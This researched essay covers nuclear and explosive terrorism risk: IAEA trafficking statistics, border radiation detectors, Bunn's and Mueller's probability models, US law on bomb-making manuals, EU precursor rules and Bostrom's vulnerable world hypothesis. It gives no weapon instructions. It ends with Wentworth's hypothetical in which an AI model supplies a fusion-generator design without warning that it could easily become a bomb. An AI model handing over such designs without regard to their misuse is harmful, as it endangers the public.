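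In February 2004 a London-based Arabic newspaper reported that al-Qaeda had bought nuclear weapons from Ukraine in 1998. Sokov (2004), in *Suitcase Nukes*, pointed out that another newspaper had published much the same allegation in 1998. He had already argued that Ukraine had no such weapons left to sell by 1998. Lewis (2007), in *Suitcase Nukes*, quotes Vahid Majidi, the FBI official responsible for weapons of mass destruction, who said that no one had been able to "truly identify the existence of these devices". The failure to find one after ten years of searching is fairly good evidence that terrorists did not have one, but weaker evidence that Russia never lost one.

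### Counting the thefts that someone noticed

Information about stolen material is better than information about stolen weapons, because governments report incidents to the IAEA. Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026) gives the latest total as 4,626 incidents from 1993 to 2025. The agency judged that 359 of them, nearly 8%, probably involved trafficking or malicious use, and it could not tell for about 24%. The remaining two-thirds or so probably involved neither, and include cases of unauthorised disposal.

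Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026) counts 730 thefts or attempted thefts within the same total. That is about twice the number of probable trafficking cases, presumably because many thieves do not know or care that what they took is radioactive. For 2024, the IAEA (2025) received 147 reports, of which only three probably involved trafficking or malicious use and 21 were unclear.

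Most entries in the database have little to do with nuclear weapons, because it covers every kind of radioactive material, including sources that could never be part of a bomb. Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security researcher at Harvard, reports in *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism* (2006) that by 2005 the agency had documented only 18 seizures of stolen plutonium or highly enriched uranium that the governments concerned were willing to confirm. He knew of other cases that governments would not confirm.

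These figures cannot show how much material has gone missing, because reporting is voluntary and governments can report only the incidents they know about. The 359 detected cases would imply about 400 in all if the authorities caught nine traffickers in ten, but about 3,600 if they caught one in ten. To estimate the chance of getting caught, an analyst would need to know how many traffickers escaped detection. A rise in reports could mean more theft or better policing.

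Bunn noticed that none of the known sellers of stolen plutonium or highly enriched uranium appeared to have found a real buyer. Perhaps the black market barely works because buyers and sellers have good reason to fear that the other is a swindler or a policeman. Or perhaps the competent thieves had a buyer before they started and were never caught. Bunn thought the first explanation more likely but could not rule out the second.

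### Detectors at the border

Even if nuclear material is already missing, a government can try to detect it at the border. In October 2002 the United States began installing radiation portal monitors at its ports and border crossings. These are large fixed detectors that trucks and containers pass through. In March 2006 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, reported that the Department of Homeland Security had installed 670 monitors, was behind schedule for its goal of 3,034, and had no reliable estimate of the cost.

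An ordinary monitor detects radiation but cannot identify the source, so it also sounds an alarm for everyday goods that are naturally slightly radioactive. In 2005 the department began work on the advanced spectroscopic portal, a monitor that was supposed to tell harmless radiation from dangerous radiation by itself. The department planned to replace many of its existing detectors at a cost of $2 billion to $3 billion. GAO's *Combating Nuclear Smuggling*, a statement to Congress in March 2007, put the price of each new monitor at six times that of an ordinary one and found that the department's own cost-benefit analysis did not support the purchase.

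Congress then refused to let the department buy the machines in bulk until it certified that they would bring a "significant increase in operational effectiveness". One of the department's several tests was whether the new monitors sent at least 80% fewer trucks with harmless cargo for further inspection.

GAO's *Combating Nuclear Smuggling* (2013) reports that in field trials in 2009 and 2010 the machines still gave too many false alarms, and sometimes would not switch on or could not keep running for a full day of testing. The department cancelled the programme in October 2011, after spending roughly $230 million over five years, according to Government Executive's *Homeland Security cancels troubled radiation detector effort* (2011). GAO also had some reservations about the cancellation, because it found inconsistencies in the department's analysis of the settings used in the trials.

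GAO's *Radiation Portal Monitors* (2016) found almost 1,400 of the old monitors in place, fewer than half the original goal. The department had expected each to last about 13 years, but nearly all still worked and could probably continue until at least 2030. It therefore gave up on replacing the whole fleet and planned to install better machines at selected ports, mainly to reduce false alarms. In 2022 HSToday reported on another audit, which found that the 216 replacements were more than three years late and had given more false alarms in tests than planned.

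### Ten thousand false alarms for one true one

The auditors and the department spent so much effort on false alarms because smuggled weapons are so rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 million containers enter a country in a year and that one of them holds a nuclear weapon. The detectors sound an alarm for 99% of weapons and for only 0.1% of harmless containers. That would be an excellent test by most standards. But 0.1% of 10 million is 10,000, so officers will hear about 10,000 false alarms and, if all goes well, one true one:

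chance that an alarm is real = 0.99 / (0.99 + 10,000) ≈ 1 in 10,000

The alarm still raises the chance that this container holds the weapon almost a thousandfold, from one in 10 million. The chance remains small because it started so low. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem, because the result depends on how common such weapons are to begin with.

If the detectors caught 99.9% of weapons instead of 99%, officers would still have to deal with 10,000 false alarms, whereas cutting the false-positive rate by 80% would leave them with 2,000. This is why the department demanded a large reduction in needless inspections from its new machine but, by the auditors' calculations, only a marginal improvement in detecting threats.

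Ten thousand alarms a year is about 27 a day, which a large country could manage if it had a good way to check them. A second test with the same error rates would leave only ten false alarms and would still catch the weapon 98% of the time. But it helps this much only if its errors have different causes from the first test's. A naturally radioactive load that sets off one detector will set off another of the same type too. American officers therefore finish with a handheld instrument that can identify the source of the radiation.

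According to the National Academies, more than 20 million containers were passing through American scanners each year by 2011. At the hypothetical error rate of one in 1,000, that would mean more than 20,000 false alarms a year. In most years, presumably, no container holds a weapon, so every alarm is false. An officer could work for decades without hearing a true alarm, which makes it hard to stay alert.

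Bunn thought detectors might also push smugglers onto riskier routes, but he expected the effect to be modest. He compared a country that relies on its border to a football team defending its own goal line, if that line were thousands of kilometres long.

### Bunn's model

Whether any of this is worth billions of dollars depends on how likely an attack is. By 2006, informed people's estimates of the chance of a nuclear terrorist attack on a major city within ten years ranged from 1% to 50%. Bunn wanted to break the question into parts so that people who disagreed about the answer could find out which part they disagreed about, though he did not claim that he could settle the question.

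Bunn's model starts with the number of groups that want a nuclear weapon and have some chance of getting one. Each group has some probability of making a serious attempt in a given year, and each attempt follows one of four routes: theft by outsiders, theft with the help of an insider, purchase on the black market, or a gift or sale by a government. If the attempt succeeds, the group must still turn what it has into a working weapon, then deliver and detonate it. Bunn used what he called one plausible set of values.

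| Route to a weapon or material | Chance that a group chooses it | Chance that it works | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft by outsiders | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Theft with an insider | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| Black market | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| Supply by a state | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| All routes | 1.0 | | 0.20 |

An attempt therefore has a 20% chance of getting a weapon or the material for one. Bunn put the chance of turning it into a working weapon, the step where technical advice from a person or an AI model would matter most, at 40%, and the chance of delivering and detonating it at 70%. Multiplying these gives the chance that a single attempt ends in a nuclear explosion:

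0.20 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.056

He assumed two groups, each with a 30% chance of making an attempt in any year, so the world should expect 0.6 attempts a year. The chance of at least one attack is then

in one year: 1 − (1 − 0.056)^0.6 ≈ 0.034

in ten years: 1 − (1 − 0.034)^10 ≈ 0.29

With the cost of an attack at $4 trillion, the expected loss over ten years comes to about $1.17 trillion.

The 29% estimate made the article famous, and by coincidence it matched the average answer in Senator Richard Lugar's 2005 survey of security experts. Bunn cared more about how better security would change the estimate. If it halved the chance that either kind of theft would succeed, cut the chance of a successful black-market purchase by 40% and discouraged a fifth of all attempts, the ten-year risk would fall from 29% to 14%. He thought modest spending might achieve this, because thieves look for the least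 protected site. A country with enough well-guarded material for a thousand bombs may add less to the risk than one with enough badly guarded material for ten.

He also modeled a counterterrorism policy that eliminates a fifth of the groups and makes the rest 40% less likely to succeed. The article gives a ten-year risk of 9.4% for this policy, which would make it clearly better than securing the material. But the calculation seems to mistakenly use 0.034, the yearly risk of an attack, instead of 0.056, the chance that an attempt succeeds. With 0.056, the risk is about 15%, almost the same as for securing the material.

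Estimates like Bunn's alarmed people partly because small yearly risks accumulate. At a risk of 10% a year, an attack within 50 years is almost certain, and even at 1% a year the chance is about 39%. According to an essay from NDU Press (2018), the investor Warren Buffett considered nuclear terrorism virtually inevitable and forbade his companies to insure against it.

### Mueller's twenty barriers

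The political scientist John Mueller looked at much the same events and saw almost no danger. His article *Calming Our Nuclear Jitters*, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, listed 20 barriers to what he considered a group's most promising path, stealing fissile material and building a bomb from it. Each barrier might be surmountable, but the group would have to overcome all of them. It would need, among other things, corrupt insiders who did not betray it, a team of skilled people who could vanish from their ordinary lives without arousing suspicion, and trustworthy helpers in the target country.

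Mueller first gave the terrorists a 50% chance at each barrier, which he regarded as heavily biased in their favour. Their chance of passing all 20 is then

0.5^20 ≈ 1 in 1,050,000

With a one-in-three chance at each, which he thought somewhat more realistic, it falls to about one in 3.5 billion.

Mueller accepted that an improbable disaster can be worth preventing, but he thought a risk could be so small that people should put it aside, as Americans do with the possibility that Britain might attack them with its nuclear submarines. He also objected to how people described the damage. Oppenheimer had said that a smuggled bomb could destroy New York, but Mueller calculated that the blast from a Hiroshima-sized weapon would cover about 1% of the city's area. In 2022, the Cato Institute was still calling the likelihood of terrorists acquiring a nuclear weapon "vanishingly low".

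### Why the two estimates are so far apart

Downes and Hobbs (2017), in *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk*, found that published estimates differed by up to nine orders of magnitude, a factor of a billion. Their extremes were Mueller's one in three billion and the view of Graham Allison, another Harvard scholar, that an attack was more likely than not. They treated both as yearly probabilities, which overstates the disagreement a little, because Mueller's figure is for a single attempt and Bunn cites Allison's as an estimate for a decade. Although Bunn and Mueller had read many of the same sources, Bunn's 5.6% for a single attempt is still about 60,000 times Mueller's higher figure and nearly 200 million times his lower one.

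Much of the difference comes from the number of steps. Bunn has three stages: get the material, make the weapon, and use it. At 50% each, three stages would give a 12.5% chance of success, which is not vanishingly small. If Bunn had split his 5.6% evenly over 20 barriers, he would have needed a chance of about 87% at each. So the two of them could be disagreeing about whether a typical barrier stops half of all groups or one in eight. That seems like an ordinary difference of opinion, but it becomes enormous when compounded over 20 barriers. An analyst who divides a task into more steps should raise the chance of success at each one to compensate, which is easy to forget.

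Multiplying the same 50% twenty times also ignores that a group which has passed ten barriers is more likely than other groups to pass the eleventh, because the skill, money and discipline that help with one barrier help with the others. Suppose half of all groups are competent and have a 90% chance at each barrier, while the other half have a 10% chance. The average chance at any single barrier is still 50%. But a competent group has about a 12% chance (0.9^20) of passing all 20, and the other groups have almost none, so the average over all groups is about 6%, or one in 16 instead of one in a million. This is very close to Bunn's figure.

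Dependence between the steps can also work against the terrorists. If the owner of the material notices the theft, every later step becomes harder because the police of several countries will be looking for the thieves. Mueller stresses this point, which is probably the best defence of his low estimates.

A group that fails to recruit one engineer can ask another. If it had three tries at each of Mueller's 20 barriers, with a 50% chance each time, it would have an 87.5% chance of passing any one barrier and about a 7% chance of passing all 20. Three tries is too generous for some barriers, because a group that tries to bribe the wrong guard may be caught, but it is more reasonable for technical work in a safe place. Repeating the whole attempt makes much less difference. At Bunn's rate of six attempts in ten years, Mueller's one in a million chance of success rises to about one in 175,000.

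There is hardly any data, so neither man derived his numbers from it. Bunn based his black-market estimates on two groups that tried to buy nuclear material, al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, neither of which obtained any. He said that his 20% chance of success there might be too high. He also said that the known attempts suggested a yearly rate of 10% to 20% per group, but that he used 30% to allow for undetected ones. With the lower rates, his ten-year risk would be between 11% and 21%. Mueller's 50% and one in three are simply round numbers.

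Bunn and Mueller also disagreed about the hardest technical step. Bunn cited a 1977 study for Congress that concluded a small group without access to secrets could potentially make a crude bomb once it had the material. Mueller quoted two Swiss government physicists who thought a group without a state behind it could hardly do so. The Nth Country Experiment doesn't settle the question, because its physicists never had to build anything.

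Downes and Hobbs concluded that nuclear terrorism is a "virtual risk", one that people know too little about for any probability to mean much. They also objected to multiplying probabilities along a chain of steps, because engineers developed the method for machines, and terrorists change their plans in response to new defences. After airports introduced metal detectors, hijackings fell, but terrorists turned to other kinds of attack that killed about as many people. A model like Bunn's uses the probability that a group will choose the black market as an input, but that choice depends on the defences the model is supposed to help governments plan. Bunn acknowledged the problem but did not build it into his equations.

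They still found Bunn's model useful for organising an argument, and that seems right. It identifies the inputs that matter and lets anyone replace them, as Bunn invited readers to do. His 29% estimate deserves little weight. Mueller's estimate of one in three billion deserves even less, because it depends on 20 guesses and assumes the barriers are independent, which they almost certainly are not.

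The years since then have provided a little evidence about which estimate is closer. If the yearly risk had stayed at Bunn's 3.4%, the chance of getting from 2006 to 2026 without an attack would have been about 50%. On Mueller's figures, it would have been almost 100%. The absence of an attack therefore shifts the odds towards Mueller by a factor of about two, which is tiny compared with the gap between their estimates. The risk may also have fallen since 2006, because governments spent billions of dollars on securing nuclear material and their leaders held four summits on the subject between 2010 and 2016.

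The choice of estimate matters greatly for budgets. Bunn calculated that even a 1% risk over ten years of an attack causing $4 trillion of damage would mean an expected loss of $4 billion a year, more than the total planned cost of the cancelled detectors. If the risk were one in 175,000, the expected loss would be about $23 million over the whole decade, a tenth of what the department spent on the detectors before cancelling them.

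Mueller's case is strongest on what terrorists have tried to do. After the Taliban fell in 2001, American experts went through the documents al-Qaeda had left in Afghanistan and found no credible information that it had obtained fissile material or a nuclear weapon. Files on a computer there showed that the organisation had set aside $2,000 to $4,000 for research on weapons of mass destruction, mostly for crude chemical work. A memo on an al-Qaeda laptop seized in Pakistan in 2004 advised members not to waste time on weapons beyond their reach: "Make use of that which is available".

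## 1971 to 2022: conventional bombs, public instructions and the control of ingredients

Most terrorists have done what that al-Qaeda memo advised and used conventional explosives. These are harder to control than nuclear weapons because their ingredients have ordinary uses in homes, farms and factories, so a bomb-maker's purchases look much like anyone else's. One or two people can do the work in a rented house. Governments also never had much chance of keeping the knowledge secret, because miners, farmers, soldiers and engineers need it.

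### Manuals on open shelves

In 1971 an American company published a bomb-making manual by a young opponent of the Vietnam War. It reportedly sold more than two million copies, although its author later asked for it to go out of print. In April 1995 a bomb killed 168 people at a federal building in Oklahoma City, and within hours someone had posted instructions for a similar bomb on the internet. Congress took up the problem of public bomb-making instructions in earnest after the attack.

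That June the Senate unanimously backed a proposal by Senator Dianne Feinstein to make it a crime to teach or distribute such information while intending or knowing that someone would probably use it for a crime. House and Senate negotiators removed the proposal from the final bill and ordered a study instead.

The resulting U.S. Department of Justice report (1997) concluded that anyone who wanted instructions could easily get them. Its staff found at least 50 publications in a quick search of the Library of Congress, and more than 110 texts on a single website. Ordinary handbooks for road-builders, farmers and soldiers contained equally useful information. One suspect in Kansas told investigators that he had built his bomb from a magazine article about the hunt for a murderer, a source that a ban on manuals would probably not cover.

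The U.S. Department of Justice was less sure how much harm the instructions did. Between 1985 and June 1996, investigators of at least 30 bombings and four attempted bombings recovered literature that suspects had obtained from the internet. Bombing incidents in the United States rose almost fourfold between 1984 and 1994, but the department said it had no data on how much of the rise, if any, was due to the instructions. The internet can hardly explain most of it, because few households were online by 1994. Finding a manual in a bomber's home also doesn't show that he would have failed without it, so such finds don't measure uplift. Two million copies of one book were in circulation, and the great majority of owners presumably never bombed anything.

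The same report counted about 117 threats since 1970 to set off a nuclear device. Roughly half came with sketches or descriptions taken from public sources, including thrillers. As far as the department knew, nobody had built a working nuclear device from published information. The people making these threats also had access to published information, but they could not buy the materials they would have needed.

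### The 1999 law and its limits

American law already punished people who helped with a bombing, but it left a gap. To convict someone of conspiracy, a prosecutor had to prove an agreement to commit the crime. Aiding and abetting required that the crime take place and that the helper want it to succeed. Someone who sold instructions to a customer he knew was planning an attack, without caring whether it succeeded, might have committed neither offence.

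The First Amendment made the gap hard to close. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969) the Supreme Court held that the government may punish advocacy of crime only if the speaker means to incite imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. A manual in a library rarely meets that test. The government also generally may not punish people for publishing truthful, lawfully obtained information, even if someone could use it to cause harm. But it can punish speech that is part of carrying out a crime, such as coaching an accomplice.

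The department's lawyers therefore recommended narrowing Feinstein's proposal to people who intended a crime, or who knew that a particular recipient was planning one. It would no longer cover someone who knew only that some unknown reader would probably misuse a book. Feinstein and her allies had failed again in 1996 and 1997, and they also failed in 1998. Congress passed the narrower version in 1999, as part of a bill for the relief of a single energy company.

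The Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003) describes the two offences that the law created. One is teaching or distributing the information while intending someone to use it for a federal crime of violence. The other is giving it to someone while knowing that they intend such a crime. Either can lead to up to 20 years in prison.

The Domestic Policy Council's *Report on Bombmaking Information on the Internet*, a White House memo, had predicted that the tighter test was more likely to be constitutional but would allow fewer cases. Both predictions proved right. By the time prosecutors charged Rod Coronado, a former environmental radical, over a speech in San Diego, they had won only one conviction under the law, according to the ABA Journal's *Radical Claims Right to Make Bomb Speech*. An appeal court had overturned it, though not on constitutional grounds. In the *Order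 Denying Motion to Dismiss Indictment*, the judge in Coronado's case refused to strike down the part of the law that deals with intent.

The Fourth Circuit's *United States of America v. Christopher Clark Arthur* (2025) later addressed the part that deals with knowledge. Arthur ran a company that sold manuals and training. After a fatal incident involving one of his customers, the FBI searched the customer's home and found 14 live bombs identical to those in Arthur's manuals. An informant then told Arthur that he expected federal agents to return to his house and wanted to be ready for them. For a fee, Arthur spent three hours teaching him how to prepare. A jury convicted Arthur, and the judge sentenced him to 25 years on this and other charges.

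The Fourth Circuit upheld the law by two votes to one in December 2025. The majority reasoned that someone who teaches bomb-making to a person he knows to be planning violence is helping to commit the crime. They added that a man who sends a book on bombs to ten people has not broken this part of the law if he learns only afterwards that one of them is planning an attack. Arthur's lawyer acknowledged that the case was one of the first of its kind in 26 years.

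Judge Gregory objected in dissent that the law makes a speaker's guilt depend on what the listener intends. He imagined a physics professor who receives a menacing letter from someone planning to attend a lecture. A prosecutor seems unlikely to charge the professor, but Gregory worried that cautious people would keep quiet anyway. The majority was confident that such cases are far-fetched, which doesn't fully address his worry.

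The law can therefore punish a teacher who knows what his pupil is planning, but it does much less about a manual that strangers download or a company whose software answers strangers' questions.

### What a manual leaves out

How much that matters depends on what a reader can do with a manual alone. In *Organizational Learning and Islamic Militancy* (2008), the political scientist Michael Kenney argued that most readers can't do much. He had interviewed 88 people in Britain and Spain, including police and intelligence officers, journalists, Muslim activists and a few active or former militants.

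Kenney used two ancient Greek words to distinguish kinds of knowledge. *Techne* is technical knowledge that is the same everywhere and that a teacher can write down as a series of steps. *Mētis* is the practical skill people develop by doing something repeatedly. It overlaps with tacit knowledge but also includes local cunning, such as knowing how to move around a city without attracting attention. Kenney thought the internet spread *techne* well but *mētis* poorly.

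His favourite example was the attempt in the summer of 2007 to bomb central London and Glasgow airport, by a group that included medical doctors. Their devices did not work as planned. They were better educated than the men who had bombed London's transport system two years earlier, but two of those men had trained in Pakistan. Another British group, five of whom were convicted in London over a 2004 plot, had practised beforehand. One of their test explosions worked and another failed, so they learned something about their own materials that they could not have learned from a manual. Even the Madrid bombers of 2004, who obtained ready-made explosives, reportedly tested their equipment first.

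Many of the manuals were also wrong. Kenney spent most of a day reviewing several of them with an explosives expert who advised the British and American governments. The expert thought a competent person could build something dangerous from some of the recipes, but that for every one that worked, four or five were "rubbish". A beginner could not tell which recipes worked, and anyone with enough expertise to tell would probably not need the manual. Kenney warned that the sample was small and the evidence far from conclusive.

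By the expert's figures, a beginner who picks one recipe at random has a one-in-six to one-in-five chance of getting a sound one. If he picks three, the chance that at least one is sound rises to 42–49%. Bad recipes therefore protect the public mainly when each failure harms the bomb-maker or exposes him, for example through an injury or a visit from the police.

Practice carries that cost, which is why Kenney thought it mattered so much. His *Organizational Learning and Islamic Militancy* (National Institute of Justice, 2010) describes militants who, for fear of discovery, may let trainees set off a bomb only on the last day of a course. That keeps the course secret but leaves the trainees inexperienced, and inexperienced people make mistakes that an alert police officer may notice. In terms of the deterrence inequality, rehearsing raises the chance of getting caught before the attack but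 lowers the chance that the attack fails.

Kenney acknowledged some exceptions. The bombers who struck Casablanca in 2003 and a Cairo bazaar in 2005 reportedly worked from instructions they had downloaded. He replied that such bombs had limited destructive power and that the attackers might have practised. His point about practice is fair, but his claim of limited power is hard to reconcile with his own figure of 45 deaths in Casablanca. In *Beyond the Internet*, Kenney (2010) still maintained that the limited value of online material was one likely reason al-Qaeda had not used it more for training.

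Gill, Corner and colleagues, in *Terrorist Use of the Internet by the Numbers*, later studied the role of the internet in a much larger sample of 223 people whom British courts had convicted of terrorism, or who had died carrying out an attack in Britain, between 1990 and 2014. Those who used or planned to use an IED were significantly more likely than the others to have learned online. So were those whose attacks killed someone.

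VOX-Pol's *Terrorist Use of the Internet by the Numbers*, a summary of the research, reports that 54% of the offenders over the whole period had learned something online about what they meant to do, rising to 76% from 2012 onwards. IED plotters were 3.34 times more likely to have done so than the other offenders. This figure is probably an odds ratio, as is usual in such studies, so the difference in likelihood would be smaller than it sounds. If half of the other offenders learned online, an odds ratio of 3.34 would mean that about 77% of the IED plotters did.

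These results only partly weaken Kenney's argument. Among people who plotted an attack, those who had been to a training camp were also more likely to have learned online, which suggests that many used the internet alongside practice rather than in place of it. Gill and colleagues relied on public sources, often news reports, and had to count any unreported activity as absent. They also could not measure whether online learning made an attack more likely to succeed. But the people attempting the most technical attacks evidently found online material worth looking for, which is hard to reconcile with the view that nearly all of it was useless.

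Both studies covered the internet when it consisted of documents and discussion forums. The beginner Kenney describes had a manual full of errors and no chatbot to ask about them.

### Watching the ingredients

Governments that can't do much about the instructions can still try to control the ingredients. The European Union adopted rules on explosives precursors in 2013, which applied from September 2014. The rules restricted the general public's access to certain chemicals and required businesses to report suspicious purchases, thefts and disappearances (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2018). The EU also wanted these chemicals to move freely between its members, because many firms use them legitimately.

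Sales limits keep the most dangerous products away from ordinary shoppers, most of whom can use something else. People with a good reason to buy these products can get a licence after officials check their reason and background. For other sales, the authorities ask sellers to report orders that seem to make no sense.

These measures work better together because of the base-rate problem that also affected the port detectors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that private customers make a million purchases of a product each year, ten of them by bomb-makers. Sellers report half of the bomb-makers' purchases and 1% of the rest. The police then receive five useful reports and about 10,000 useless ones. If a limit on sales removes 98% of the innocent purchases, the useless reports fall to about 200.

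Restricting a product also creates a warning sign, because few innocent people will try hard to buy it without a licence. This warning is a weaker version of the "red light" in the 1946 plan, because a bomb-maker may steal the product or use an unrestricted one instead.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148* (2019) replaced the earlier rules. It ended an arrangement in which some countries let the public buy restricted products if the seller recorded the sale, and it gave online marketplaces their own duties. According to EU Monitor's *Regulation 2019/1148* (2019), the regulation has applied since 1 February 2021 and has no end date. The European Commission had until 2 February 2026 to evaluate it.

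The United States has moved more slowly. In August 2016 the Department of Homeland Security, which was trying to write rules for a single chemical, asked the National Academies to study the options. Medical Xpress (2017) reports that the committee sorted precursors into three groups by how useful they are to bomb-makers and how often they have been used, and put ten in the highest-priority group. The National Academies' *New Report Calls for Greater Oversight of Precursor Chemicals* (2017) describes the committee's particular concern about shops and online retailers, which had much less oversight than large chemical plants.

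The committee compared several approaches, including a ban on sales to private buyers, licensing, sales registers and voluntary measures by retailers, but did not choose one. Chemical Facility Security News (2017), a specialist blog, found six broad recommendations in the study and no quick solution. The National Academies' *Reducing the Threat of Improvised Explosive Device Attacks* (2018) points out that many American bombers use explosive materials already on sale, so restricting precursors could not end the threat.

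The study did not lead to an American equivalent of the European licensing system. A separate programme required high-risk chemical plants to protect their stocks from thieves and attackers, but Congress let it lapse in July 2023.

The evidence that precursor controls help is thin. The European Commission names five terrorist attacks between 2015 and 2019 that used home-made explosives, including those in Paris, Brussels and Manchester. All five came after the first European rules took effect, so the rules did not stop every determined bomber. An evaluation before the 2019 reform also found significant problems. But nobody knows how many people gave up, or settled for a less deadly weapon, because they could not get the precursors they wanted.

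Individual cases give more reason to think that reporting suspicious purchases can help. In February 2011 a chemical supplier told the FBI about a suspicious order from Khalid Aldawsari, a student in Texas. Investigators found that he had been researching targets and collecting materials for a bomb, and a court later sentenced him to life in prison. But a report is useful only if somebody acts on it. Months before Anders Behring Breivik bombed the government quarter in Oslo in July 2011, Norwegian customs officers gave his name to the security service because of a chemical purchase, and the service did not follow it up in time.

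## 2019 to 2024: the first warnings that AI could make such weapons easier

Societies survive home-made bombs, despite weak controls on the ingredients, because each bomb kills relatively few people. They have survived nuclear weapons partly because fissile material is scarce. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom asked what would happen if a weapon as powerful as a nuclear bomb could be made from ingredients as common as those in a home-made bomb.

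The worry was old. The consultants behind the 1946 plan had written that protection would be vastly harder if atomic energy could come from clay or iron, and the EA Forum's *Vulnerable world hypothesis* traces a looser version to a speech Bertrand Russell gave in the House of Lords in 1945. Bostrom defined the idea and drew some uncomfortable conclusions from it. His paper is about technology in general, and AI is only a small part of it.

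### Bostrom's urn

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one so far, which he attributes to luck.

That last claim seems to contradict MacKenzie and Spinardi, who thought the world could partly "uninvent" nuclear weapons by letting designers' skills die out. But a weapon that anyone can make requires no special skill that could be lost.

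In his main example, Bostrom imagines that the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, had also found a way to set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. This is physically impossible, but the example shows which controls depend on the weapon being hard to make.

In Bostrom's thought experiment, secrecy would fail early. Szilard could not persuade other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why. If the government closed the physics departments, the dismissed physicists would wonder why, and some would work out the danger. Scientists abroad would discover it independently. Governments could not lock up the world's glass and metal either, though after losing a few cities they might try, with house searches and summary executions. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, society falls apart until nobody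 can assemble a bomb.

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing things that almost everyone condemns, and cannot reliably solve global problems together. People also have a wide range of motives, and a few of them, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

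Bostrom also includes other dangers, such as a technology that rewards whichever superpower strikes first. For easily made weapons, whether the world counts as vulnerable depends on both how easy they are to make and how destructive they are. He thinks the world might not count as vulnerable if five semi-skilled people needed a year to make one bulky, low-yield nuclear device, because most cities would probably survive. It would count as vulnerable if the same effort produced a disease that could kill billions. If an AI model solved every technical problem of bomb-making but fissile material stayed as scarce as it is now, the world would be less dangerous than one where five such people could build a device in a year.

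Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. In a world of 8 billion people, one in a million is 8,000. He estimates that halving the group would reduce the risk by only 5% to 10%, which seems surprisingly little. His reason is that nobody knows how many attackers a new weapon would require to devastate civilisation. It might be one, ten or several thousand, and he treats each order of magnitude as about equally likely. Cutting the group from 8,000 to 4,000 prevents disaster only if the number required lies between those two figures, and the chance of that is

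log 2 / log 8,000 ≈ 0.30 / 3.90 ≈ 8%

### Watching everyone

Bostrom therefore doubts that persuasion can do much. He also thinks that halting technological development would be hopeless and catastrophic, though he would slow the most dangerous research and speed up protective work, such as better ways to detect secret weapons programmes. He sees only two general remedies, and many of the dangers would require both. The first is policing that can intercept almost anyone who starts preparing an act of mass destruction. The second is global governance strong enough to stop states from using such technologies themselves. It would also have to make every state police its own people, because attackers could shelter in any country that refused.

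Bostrom illustrates what such policing might involve with a "High-tech Panopticon", named after an eighteenth-century prison design in which guards could watch every inmate. Everyone would wear a device with cameras and microphones around their neck. AI would interpret the recordings as they arrived and pass anything suspicious to a human officer. Bostrom calculated that if the cost fell to about $140 per person a year, the whole world could be monitored for less than 1% of its economic output.

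Bostrom acknowledges that such surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and punish harmless eccentrics. If a bad ideology captured a world government, no country would be left outside it to show an alternative. He concludes only that the hypothesis is one reason to build the system, and a stronger reason the more likely the hypothesis is to be true. Some early readers feared that the image of the panopticon would spread without these caveats. In the online discussion *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis (Nick Bostrom's new paper)*, one worried about making it "too sticky a meme", though the lack of press coverage was some reassurance.

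Bostrom argues against waiting for a real threat before building the system, because it would take years to build and the warning might come only days ahead. He suggests that governments could build it in advance and leave it mostly unused, but admits that this risks "turnkey totalitarianism". To reduce that risk, several independent bodies might have to agree before anyone could use it. He also argues that a system built in calm times might prevent a worse one from being built in a panic. This argument is weaker, because a government that panicked later would already have the cameras.

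False positives would also be a serious problem. Bostrom expects that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would support jailing a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. Even that ratio would be hard to achieve. If the system flagged 99% of the 8,000 plotters and 0.1% of everyone else, it would flag 7,920 plotters and about 8 million innocent people, or roughly a thousand innocent people for every plotter. To get down to a hundred, it could flag only one innocent person in 10,000.

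The economist Robin Hanson responded to an early version in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018). He doubted that small groups were becoming able to do more and more damage. Many people in the technology industry were warning of this, but he had yet to see a data series that showed it for guns, bombs, poison or anything else. He also worried that "bad cases make bad law", meaning that planning around very unlikely extremes may produce poor policy for ordinary life.

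Hanson has a point about the evidence. Even the Justice Department's study of bomb-making instructions could not show that the instructions had made bombings more common. However, the hypothesis doesn't require a steady trend, because a single discovery could suddenly make the world vulnerable. That makes it hard to refute or support, and someone could use it to justify almost any amount of surveillance. Bostrom regards its truth as an open question and thinks only that nobody should be confident it is false. This is reasonable, but it is a weak basis for making everyone wear a camera. His near-term suggestions are far milder and closer to the European rules on explosives precursors. They include background checks for some laboratory staff and stricter rules on who may buy certain supplies.

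### Wentworth's fusion generator

*The Fusion Power Generator Scenario*, posted in August 2020 by the AI safety researcher John Wentworth (johnswentworth, 2020), describes a danger that begins with someone who means no harm, unlike the people in Bostrom's story who destroy cities on purpose. It involves "GPT-N", an imaginary successor to GPT-3, the text-predicting model that OpenAI had released that summer. A user asks GPT-N for a cheap, simple fusion generator to power a house. The design works, and the user shares the plans online.

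The user does not think to ask GPT-N whether the generator could easily be turned into a bomb. The question would have produced a yes, but without it, nothing prompts GPT-N to mention the risk. Other people eventually notice, but only after the plans have spread widely.

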